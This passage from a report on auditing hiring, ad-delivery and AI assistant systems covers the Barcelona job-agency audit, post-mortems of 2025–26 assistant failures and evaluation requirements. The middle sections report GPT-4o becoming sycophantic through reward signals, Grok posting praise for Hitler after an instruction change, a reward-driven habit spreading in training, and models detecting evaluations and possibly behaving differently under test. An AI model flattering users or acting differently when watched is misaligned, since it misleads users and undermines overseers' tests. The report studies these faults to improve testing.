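Eticas, which conducted the Barcelona audit, also automated the bias calculations for hiring systems. It received EU research funding for the audit, and the agency cooperated. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024) had argued for end-to-end audits while describing the auditing software that Eticas was developing. In its example, an employer hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates, so the impact ratio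 is 1.0 even though almost no women applied. The argument is sound, but Eticas sells broad audits and benefits from the conclusion that narrow ones are insufficient. That is a reason to check how much of the evidence depends on the broader scope.

### A narrowing gap

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. If men's and women's rates had both halved, the gap would have shrunk to about 3.25 points without making women any better off relative to men.

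The actual gap shrank by more than that. If the numbers of men and women were about equal in both years, the rates would have been roughly 21% for men and 15% for women in 2017, a ratio of 0.69, and 9.7% and 8.4% in 2022, a ratio of 0.87. So women's position relative to men improved, but nobody knows why. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a retrained model or a deliberate attempt to fix the problem, and suggests that applications grew faster than vacancies. That would explain the falling rates but not necessarily the narrowing gap.

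The change over time also makes the ratios for salary, hours and age harder to interpret, because they combine all five years. A ratio of 0.786 for mid-salary jobs could be the average of a very large gap in 2017 and a small one in 2022. The paper doesn't give the salary results by year, so the problem they measure may have mostly disappeared by 2022. This is one reason to measure a system continuously instead of once.

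### Nobody over 55

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the audit's data contains effectively none of them at any stage. The abstract presents this as evidence of exclusion, though the paper later says it could also result from how the data was truncated or cleaned.

An error in the data seems more likely. If analysts had avoided older candidates or employers had rejected them, shortlisting and hiring rates would be low, but older people would still appear in the registrations. Even if people over 55 made up only 1% of the records, there would be about 5,000 of them. The oldest age group in the results runs from 46 to 55, so a rule that discarded everyone older than that would produce this pattern.

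Older people in the city were looking for work through public programmes. Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Programa Làbora Memòria 2019* (2020), the city council's report on a job programme in which Barcelona Activa is a partner, lists 6,013 participants in 2019, of whom 19.08% were aged 55 to 64 and 1.11% were 65 or over. Of the 1,671 people hired through the programme, 20.9% were aged 55 to 64, according to Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Programa Làbora Resumen de actividades 2019*.

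This evidence is indirect. Làbora serves vulnerable people referred by social services, has its own matching tool, and mostly attracts people over 45. The agency's main database could have had far fewer older users, or its registration process could have discouraged them. Counting the birth years in the original database would easily settle the question. Until someone does, neither the zero nor the audit as a whole can show whether the agency treated older candidates well or badly.

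The labour force is also a debatable benchmark for an employment agency, since many people in it already have jobs. The audit describes women as slightly overrepresented because they made up 51.5% of candidates but 47.6% of Barcelona's labour force. However, they made up 52.8% of the city's registered unemployed at the end of 2020, according to the agency's social responsibility report, so they were slightly underrepresented relative to that group.

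### Candidates, software or staff

A lower shortlisting rate for women could come from the candidates, TalentClue or the analysts, and the audit could not separate these sources. For full-time jobs, Galdón-Clavell argues that women's own preferences cannot explain the gap, because analysts choose the matches.

The agency's description of its service contradicts this. Analysts found most candidates by searching the database, but the agency also published vacancies that people could sign up for themselves. For example, Barcelona Activa's *Oferta de treball* (2022), a July notice for a job at a sailing foundation, gives a TalentClue link and says the agency will consider only people who apply through that link. Candidates could also turn down a job an analyst offered them. The agency's web page says anyone who does so will be "discarded for the selection process of that offer", which resembles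 one of the statuses in the audit's data.

If more women than men declined full-time jobs, perhaps because they cared for children, women's shortlisting rate for those jobs would fall even if every analyst was impartial. The overall discard rates were similar, at 36.9% for women and 35.4% for men, but the paper doesn't break them down for full-time jobs or report how many candidates withdrew by choice. Preferences may explain little of the gap, though the data can't rule them out.

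Education could also produce a gap without anyone treating women and men differently. Analysts shortlisted people with degrees and other higher qualifications about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many of the vacancies were for entry-level jobs. Women were 58–62% of several of the more educated groups but only 37% of people with a secondary certificate. Suppose half of all candidates have degrees, and women make up 60% of that half and 37% of the other. If analysts shortlist 9% of candidates with degrees and 15% of the rest, they shortlist 11.3% of women and 12.7% of men, a ratio of 0.89, even though women and men with the same education have identical chances.

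A ratio of 0.89 is higher than the 0.758 for full-time jobs, so education alone probably doesn't explain the full-time gap. But the audit had no data on candidates' skills, experience or detailed qualifications, which an analyst should consider. Without that data, we can't tell whether an analyst who passed over a woman for an engineering job overlooked a better candidate or chose one.

Missing gender data adds more uncertainty. The paper reports that 24% of records lack a gender, but it also reports more than 240,000 records each for men and women, which would leave hardly any of the 497,000 without one. The two figures can't describe the same set of records. If 24% of the women considered for mid-salary jobs had no recorded gender, including them would raise the ratio from 0.786 to above 0.80, provided analysts had shortlisted about 8% of them, compared with 7.43% of the other women. Closing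 the gap completely would take a rate of nearly 16%. It is therefore unclear whether the ratio falls below the four-fifths benchmark, but the missing records are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

The significance tests treat every record as independent, although one candidate can appear in many records and one analyst's habits can affect hundreds. Imana and colleagues' 2021 study of job ads has the same weakness. The audit's samples are large enough that the main gaps would probably remain significant after a correction, but the smaller differences between sectors might not.

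## AI assistants whose faults escaped testing: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude in 2025

The audits of ads and hiring all looked for differences between groups, but a fault that testing misses can also make a system worse for everyone who uses it. This happened to three AI assistants in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter people, xAI's Grok posted praise for Hitler, and Anthropic's Claude gave worse answers for several weeks. Each company later published an account of what had gone wrong. These accounts are the main evidence, but outsiders can't rerun the internal tests behind them.

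An assistant's answer depends on more than the language model, the trained network that produces the text. The company also writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives with the user's message. It may connect tools such as web search, and it runs the model on a serving system that sends each request to one of many computers. Developers call the software that turns a model into a working assistant a scaffold or harness. A fault in any of these parts can spoil the answer without showing up in a test of the model alone.

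### How reward signals shaped GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

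To train such a model, OpenAI first takes a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The ratings come from **reward signals**, each of which scores some quality of a response, such as whether it is correct or safe, or whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how heavily it weights each one.

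The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI often tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

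OpenAI has not published its weights, but a simplified example shows how changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. Suppose a user announces a plan to put all their savings into a friend's business. The model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Two new signals, which different teams have proposed, each score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is the weighted average:

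| Signals in use | Weights | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary and first new signal | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Primary and second new signal | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Training still favours the candid answer when either new signal is added alone, but it favours flattery when both are added. Each team could report that the better answer still ranked first after its change, although each change alone had narrowed that answer's lead from 0.30 to 0.06. This is similar to the failure of composition in Dwork and Ilvento's theorem, which is about fairness.

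OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part". To measure each change's effect, it would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one change, and it has published no such comparison. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company knows how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with the other changes.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

Before the release, OpenAI put the combined model through several kinds of check:

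| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
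| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy either, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Managers chose to rely on the good results from the other checks despite the testers' vague unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

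OpenAI had tested the finished model with real users, so the failure was not simply that a component audit stopped too early. The main fault was that the A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, and the update had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so a good score was likely whether or not the answers had improved. An ad platform that judged its delivery system by click rates would have the same problem.

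A more useful test would have given the old and new versions the same prompts from users who were mistaken, angry or about to do something rash, and counted how often each version went along with them. With only 200 prompts per version, a rise from 30% to 45% would be well beyond chance. Longer conversations would also have been worth testing, because OpenAI at first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

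### Withdrawing the update

OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

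OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release. It said it would do this based on proxy measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for gathering direct feedback from users, better offline and A/B tests, and announcements that list known limitations even for small updates.

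The promise to act on testers' impressions is the most important of these, because it alone could have stopped the April release with the information OpenAI already had. A sycophancy test guards against a fault the company now knows about, but catching unfamiliar faults will still depend on somebody noticing that a model seems wrong and having the authority to delay its release.

### Instructions added upstream of Grok

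On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI, which makes Grok, traced the posts to an update to code "upstream" of the bot and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

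The update to Grok went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. It added a set of old instructions to the bot's existing ones. xAI's engineers identified the lines that mattered by removing them one at a time. One line described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others instructed it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. As a result, the bot added hateful replies to threads that were already full of hateful posts. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and switched the bot off that afternoon, after the update had been active for 16 hours.

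xAI said that no other service using its models had been affected, so a test of the language model alone would have found nothing. The company also said that before it connects a new model to the X account, it tests the whole bot, including the system prompt and tools. But the July 7 change was to the surrounding code, and xAI has not said whether anyone ran those tests on it. Running the updated bot on real threads, some of them hateful, would very probably have exposed the problem. xAI did this afterwards, using simulations of the posts that had set the bot off.

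A change to Grok's published instructions may also have contributed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI had told the bot not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The instruction applied only to claims the bot could substantiate (Fortune, 2025). xAI blamed the old lines, and its line-by-line experiments are better evidence than the timing of the published change. Still, outsiders can't repeat those experiments, and the two sets of instructions encouraged similar behavior. Either way, the fault came from the instructions the model received.

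A week later xAI described a separate fault in Grok 4, in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced. When someone asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and answered with that. When asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up what xAI or the company's owner, Elon Musk, had said. A test with web search turned off would have missed both behaviors. Even a complete test of the surname question would have passed before July 8, because the first incident had not yet created the meme.

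### Claude's serving system

Claude's problems in August and September 2025 came from three bugs in the serving system, which Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes in detail.

The most widespread fault was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would handle much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the system distributed requests sent far more of them to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% were misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the peak was only 0.18%.

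Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got repeated bad answers while others had no trouble. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The fault was therefore much more common among users than the share of requests suggests. Counting ad impressions in the Meta settlement could mislead in a similar way.

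In late August, a configuration mistake on servers using Google's TPU chips caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and make obvious errors in some code. At about the same time, a change to the code that chooses each token (a small piece of text) exposed an older fault. Claude chooses each token from a list of likely candidates, and to save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely ones. The method was supposed to be inaccurate only about the least likely tokens, but under some conditions it left out the most likely one.

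Engineers had written a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding the deeper fault in the approximate method. That fault was very hard to reproduce, since the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

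Users were the first to notice the decline in Claude's output, and Anthropic thanked them on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. The company's own benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the reports seemed contradictory because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms.

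Testing the live system would have helped, but an average score could still have hidden the routing error. Suppose Claude answered 70% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the average would fall by 0.08 percentage points, too little to notice. If 16% were misrouted, it would fall by 1.6 points, which could pass for noise. Comparing the servers with one another would reveal the ten-point gap. This is the same technique as breaking down Barcelona's shortlisting rates by salary or hours.

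Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and now runs them continuously on the live system. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which would have caught the Thai and Chinese text, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

### Faster and shorter answers in Claude Code

The following spring, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

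| Date in 2026 | Change | Purpose | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found it less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26 | Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug cleared it on every later turn, making Claude forgetful | April 10 |
| April 16 | New instruction to keep replies short | Less wordy answers | Worse programming | April 20 |

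These changes did not affect developers who sent requests directly to the model. An auditor who tested the model that way would have found it as good as before, while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

Of these cases, the lower reasoning effort is the closest parallel to an ad auction. Anthropic made the change deliberately after its tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which it judged a worthwhile tradeoff. Users disagreed, but most kept the default even though they could have chosen a higher setting.

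The other two changes got through testing for different reasons. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and a separate change to the display hid it in most cases. Employees also often used a different version of the program from the one the public used. The instruction about length showed no sign of harm in several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to that prompt and has more of its staff use the public version.

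### The goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to another problem with a reward signal, this time a fairly harmless one. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their investigation.

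The mentions of goblins came from a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI compared the scores this reward gave to different answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than those without. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which were about 78 times as common per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

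However, the habit spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with or without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which probably reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI then added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its programming assistant. Testing Codex with that instruction in place could make it seem that the model no longer had the habit.

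This account has firmer evidence than the one about sycophancy, because OpenAI identified the reward and followed its effect through training. A team that tested only the Nerdy personality might have decided that a few references to goblins fit its style. To find the wider effect, testers had to check answers given to people who had never selected that personality.

### Live tests that found little

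Complaints about an assistant don't always reveal a large fault. In autumn 2025 users reported that Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved all its employees to the public setup, removed more than 60 software switches and ran evaluations directly on the live system. The team found no single large cause. Older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Results also declined when a long conversation had been automatically summarized several times, and a bug that could make the model switch languages had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

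The investigation also found that neither web search nor two months of changes to the prompts had made the results worse. A test of the model alone could not have shown this.

OpenAI's investigation may still have missed a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer (johnzfitch, 2026), describes one in a security step that runs when the program starts. By this account, the fault had been in the public version since October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and nobody reported the cause until January. The source is the developer's personal page, but it links to the public record of the report and the repair.

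### How far the comparison with ad delivery goes

The language model behind Grok was the same before and after July 7, but its input changed. In this respect it resembles the screening program in the warehouse example, which treated applicants alike.

As with ad delivery, the faults in GPT-4o and Claude Code's effort setting also arose because a company was improving some measure, which was approval for GPT-4o and speed for Claude Code. But GPT-4o differs from the hiring example because training changed the model itself, so anyone who tested it for sycophancy could have found the fault. In the hiring example, no test of the screening program could have found the women who never saw the ad.

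The comparison with ad delivery is weaker for Grok and for Claude's 2025 bugs, because those faults were mistakes. Anthropic had never agreed to lose the most likely word in exchange for speed, even though one of Claude's bugs was in a method for saving time. Once engineers find a bug, they can usually remove it with little downside. But a skew in ad delivery can arise when everything works as designed, and correcting it may mean showing the ad to fewer people or charging the advertiser more.

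Assistants are also easier to investigate. One company usually controls the model, the instructions and most of the surrounding software, so it can test them together without asking anyone's permission. Users can also see a bad answer and complain about it, and their complaints played a part in nearly all of these cases. People who are never shown a job ad are unlikely to complain, because they don't know they missed it.

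### The same model in different software

A model's test results depend partly on its scaffold, the software that surrounds it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. This difference of 9.5 points is more than twice the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as real progress between models.

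Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, testing five models on research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another had it write a plan first, and another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7, or 14 for Opus if runs that crashed because of a software defect count as failures. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

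The 28-point gap is probably larger than the scaffold's own effect. The simplest scaffold had a different set of web tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. The scores are also noisy because there were only 86 harder questions, and subtracting the lowest of three noisy scores from the highest will usually produce a gap even if the scaffolds are equally good.

Other results are smaller. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected cost. One model, Kimi K3, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another. The effect of the scaffold seems to depend heavily on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar model rankings were across scaffolds, with 1 meaning complete agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark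 and 0.15 on another, though the lower figure is very uncertain.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the most thorough study of how scaffolds affect safety, analysed 60,112 responses from six models. Each model answered questions about bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and when to refuse a request, first directly and then in three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points each. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers.

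Individual models changed much more than the averages did. On the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with the map-reduce scaffold, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Across all six models and all four setups, 34.5% of answers resisted the user's opinion, almost the same as the 33.8% for direct questions. A company that relied on the average would miss the changes in both models.

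Part of the effect may come from the scaffold changing what the questions measured rather than how the model behaved. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. Gringras found that changing from multiple-choice to open-ended questions moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks, though the two formats also used different scoring methods. Gringras also used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build most of the testing software, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

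A programming agent's score can change with computing resources or by chance, even when the model and scaffold stay the same. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, giving an agent more computing resources raised its score by up to 6 points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs and found that chance could change a model's score on a single pass through the tasks by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points.

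That makes faults like the one in Claude Code's instruction about length easy to miss. If its evaluation had the same noise, a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between one run with the instruction and one without would have a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. A real drop of 3 points would then be only 1.4 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck. With five runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to about 0.95 points, and the same drop would be about 3.2 standard deviations, large enough to detect clearly.

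## What an end-to-end evaluation should require

A useful evaluation of a whole path has to meet eight requirements. Companies could meet several of them just by keeping records, at little cost. The expensive ones involve rare outcomes, such as hires, and people whose race or gender nobody has recorded.

### 1. Name the outcome and everyone eligible for it

Before looking at any results, the evaluator should write down which outcome matters and who could have received it. For the warehouse job, the outcome could be seeing the ad, passing the screening or getting hired. The eligible group could be all qualified adults within commuting distance, or only the Facebook users who fit the employer's targeting. The second group is easier to count, but it leaves out anyone the targeting excluded. For an AI assistant, the outcome might be whether it endorses a bad plan, and the eligible group might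 be everyone who asks about a risky financial decision.

A company that chooses these definitions after seeing the figures can pick the ones that make it look best. Even when everyone is honest, the choice can change the result. In Barcelona, women were overrepresented or underrepresented among the agency's candidates depending on whether the benchmark was the city's labour force or its registered unemployed. When two reasonable definitions give different results, the evaluator should report both. This costs little money, though agreeing on the definitions may take a long argument.

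### 2. Map the stages, their goals and their owners

An end-to-end evaluation should map every step between eligibility and the outcome, showing what each step selects for, who runs it, who can change it and what records exist. The map should include settings that seem administrative, such as an ad's budget or an assistant's default effort level, because these have also affected results. Galdón-Clavell made such a map in Barcelona and found that analysts' search terms had not been recorded, which no calculation on the surviving data could have shown.

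Usually nobody is responsible for the whole path, but the organisation that starts it often pays for several of the stages and can make records a condition of the contract. The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke had a marketing vendor that owned the data on the agency's Google ads, kept no documentation and shared figures only in response to individual requests, which blocked attempts to check the ads for skew. The agency has since written a specification for the data it will demand from future vendors.

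An employer has much less power over Meta than over a small vendor, so a regulator or court may have to obtain those records. The evaluation should still name someone to report the final figure. In hiring, the employer is the natural choice because it defines the job and makes the last decision, but it shouldn't be blamed for a gap it can neither see nor change.

### 3. Record who drops out at each stage

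The company running each stage should record how many people in each group entered and how many passed, along with any reasons for rejection. These totals are enough to calculate the rates, so a platform need not give an employer the names of people who never saw its ad. But an auditor can't regroup totals later, so the company has to count the important subgroups from the start or keep individual records for a limited time.

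The main objection is privacy, since a small total can reveal something about a person. LinkedIn withheld figures for small counts, which left gaps in a 2021 study of job ads by Imana and colleagues. They recommended that platforms replace such improvised rules with **differential privacy**, which adds random noise to each answer so that it hardly depends on whether any one person is in the data. Because the amount of noise is known, an auditor can allow for it.

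*The Accountability Paradox* (2025) proposes that large platforms offer researchers a query service of this kind. It estimates that the service would take six to twelve months to build and then cost almost nothing per query. Each researcher would have a privacy budget, which limits how much information their queries can extract in total. With the standard method for counts, a budget of 1 used on a single count typically gives an answer off by about one person. If the same budget is spread over 100 counts, each answer is typically off by about 100. An error of that size hardly matters for a group of 50,000, but it could hide a real gap in a group of 300. The paper acknowledges this weakness for minority groups.

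### 4. Measure the final outcome and each stage's rate

The final outcome shows whether the whole path is unequal. The stage rates show where the inequality arises, and they can show it with far fewer people. If the rates in two groups are p and q, the number of people an evaluator needs in each group is roughly

**n = (2.576 + 0.842)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²**

The 2.576 sets the confidence level at 99%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists (the test's "power").

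| What the evaluator compares | Rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Passing one stage | 50% and 45% | About 2,300 |
| Getting hired, of those eligible | 0.10% and 0.08% | About 525,000 |
| Seeing the warehouse ad | 40% and 10% | Fewer than 50 |
| Passing the warehouse screening, of those eligible | 0.4% and 0.1% | About 6,500 |
| Getting the warehouse job, of those eligible | 0.04% and 0.01% | About 65,000 |

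The hiring rates in the second row have a ratio of 0.80, right at the four-fifths benchmark, so confirming even a gap of that size would take more than a million people. The warehouse employer had 10,000 eligible people of each sex, which is enough to show that women saw the ad less often. But only four men and one woman got jobs, and that difference could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who looked only at hires would probably report no significant difference.

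An evaluation that finds "no significant difference" should also report the range of gaps that the data can't rule out. An evaluator can combine many vacancies to get a larger sample of hires, as long as they compare men and women within each vacancy first. Otherwise, opposite gaps at two employers could cancel out.

A platform can count ad deliveries cheaply because it already has records of millions of them. Outside researchers have to buy ads to reach each person, so they could not afford to measure differences in hiring this way even if employers told them who got the jobs.

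### 5. Break the results down by subgroup

The evaluator should report results for combinations of traits as well as for each trait alone, because equal overall results can hide the exclusion of new mothers from a job ad. The evaluator should also separate results by features of the opportunity, such as salary and hours, because equal results across all jobs can hide a gap in full-time jobs.

Dividing people into more subgroups makes each group smaller. Two sexes and four racial groups give eight combinations, so the stage in the table's first row would need about 18,400 people instead of 4,600. Comparing every pair of the eight takes 28 tests, and at 99% confidence the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly one in four. The evaluator should name the most important subgroups in advance and retest any unexpected difference among other subgroups on new data.

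### 6. Test the system that people use

Several of the faults in Claude Code and Grok were in the software around the model, so the evaluator should test the live system with the same default settings, software version and account type that ordinary users have. The evaluator should also repeat each test, because an AI system can respond differently to the same input.

US government advice on this subject is still at an early stage. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026, Rao, Keller and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to conclude that companies need to keep testing AI systems after release. Tests in controlled settings can't reproduce the variety of real use, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests.

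The report describes problems more than methods. Workshop participants said they lacked standards to monitor against, and the report leaves open who should do the monitoring and how often. NIST has also drafted practical advice for a narrower purpose, automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 31, 2026. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but Rao and colleagues point out that companies often embed models in larger systems and workflows that current benchmarks don't cover.

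Live tests also affect real people. A test ad takes a slot from another ad, and a made-up application wastes a recruiter's time. Evaluators should keep such tests as small as the required sample size allows and advertise real jobs where possible.

### 7. Repeat the evaluation when a stage changes

An evaluation describes one version of a system and can be out of date before it is finished. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu et al., 2023) describes an investigation of the consumer lender Upstart. In 2020, Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to investigate the company's lending model for racial discrimination. The investigators found a legally relevant gap between Black and white applicants' approval rates. They then searched for a fairer model by trying different combinations of the applicant data the model used.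 They found one that performed somewhat worse, but Upstart had already updated its model by the time the investigation ended.

An ad platform or AI company may change something every day, so repeating the full evaluation after every change would be too much work. It is more practical to run quick automatic checks of the stage rates after each change, and a full evaluation after a major change, after an unexplained shift in any rate, and at least once a year. The yearly interval is a judgment, since research hasn't established the best one. Each result should list the software versions it covers, so that readers can tell when it no longer applies.

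### 8. Check the total benefit as well as the gap

A repair can close a gap by leveling down, so the evaluator should report how many people in each group received the opportunity before and after it, and at what cost. Suppose an ad reaches 600 of 1,000 eligible men and 400 of 1,000 eligible women, and an engineer proposes two repairs:

| | Men reached | Women reached | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
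|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 600 | 400 | 0.67 |
| Repair A | 430 | 420 | 0.98 |
| Repair B | 560 | 470 | 0.84 |

A target based only on the ratio would favour repair A, although repair B reaches more women and more men. If B also cost the employer twice as much, the choice would be harder, and the evaluator would need to report both figures. In Upturn's minimum standards for ad delivery, Ebadolahi asks platforms to raise advertisers' costs as little as possible and to tell them what a correction costs.

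Those standards also call for platforms to find out which opportunities users want to see, instead of relying on predicted relevance. A survey could count the women who would have liked to see the warehouse job but did not, a number that can't be found from click records. The survey would be an imperfect measure too, because people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

### When nobody knows people's race or gender

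Every group comparison requires knowing who belongs to each group, and platforms and employers often don't have this information. Only a few US states publish voter records that include race, which is one reason so many ad studies used North Carolina's. Elsewhere, auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses.

In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested how inferring people's race affects an audit that uses paired ads. They applied a common estimation method to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. When people were assigned a race if its estimated probability was above 50%, about 47% of those labelled Black were white, and about 14% of those labelled white were Black. They proved that, under their assumptions, such errors can't create a skew where there is none but always make a real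 one look smaller.

As a simplified example, suppose an ad reaches 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of white users, a ratio of 0.77, which fails the four-fifths benchmark. The auditor has one list of people labelled Black, half of whom are white, and another of people labelled white, 15% of whom are Black. Because each list mixes the two groups, the ad reaches 10% of the first list and 10.91% of the second. The auditor therefore measures a ratio of 0.92, which passes.

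If the auditor knows the error rates, the true figures can be recovered by solving two equations, with b and w as the rates for Black and white users:

**0.50b + 0.50w = 10%**

**0.15b + 0.85w = 10.91%**

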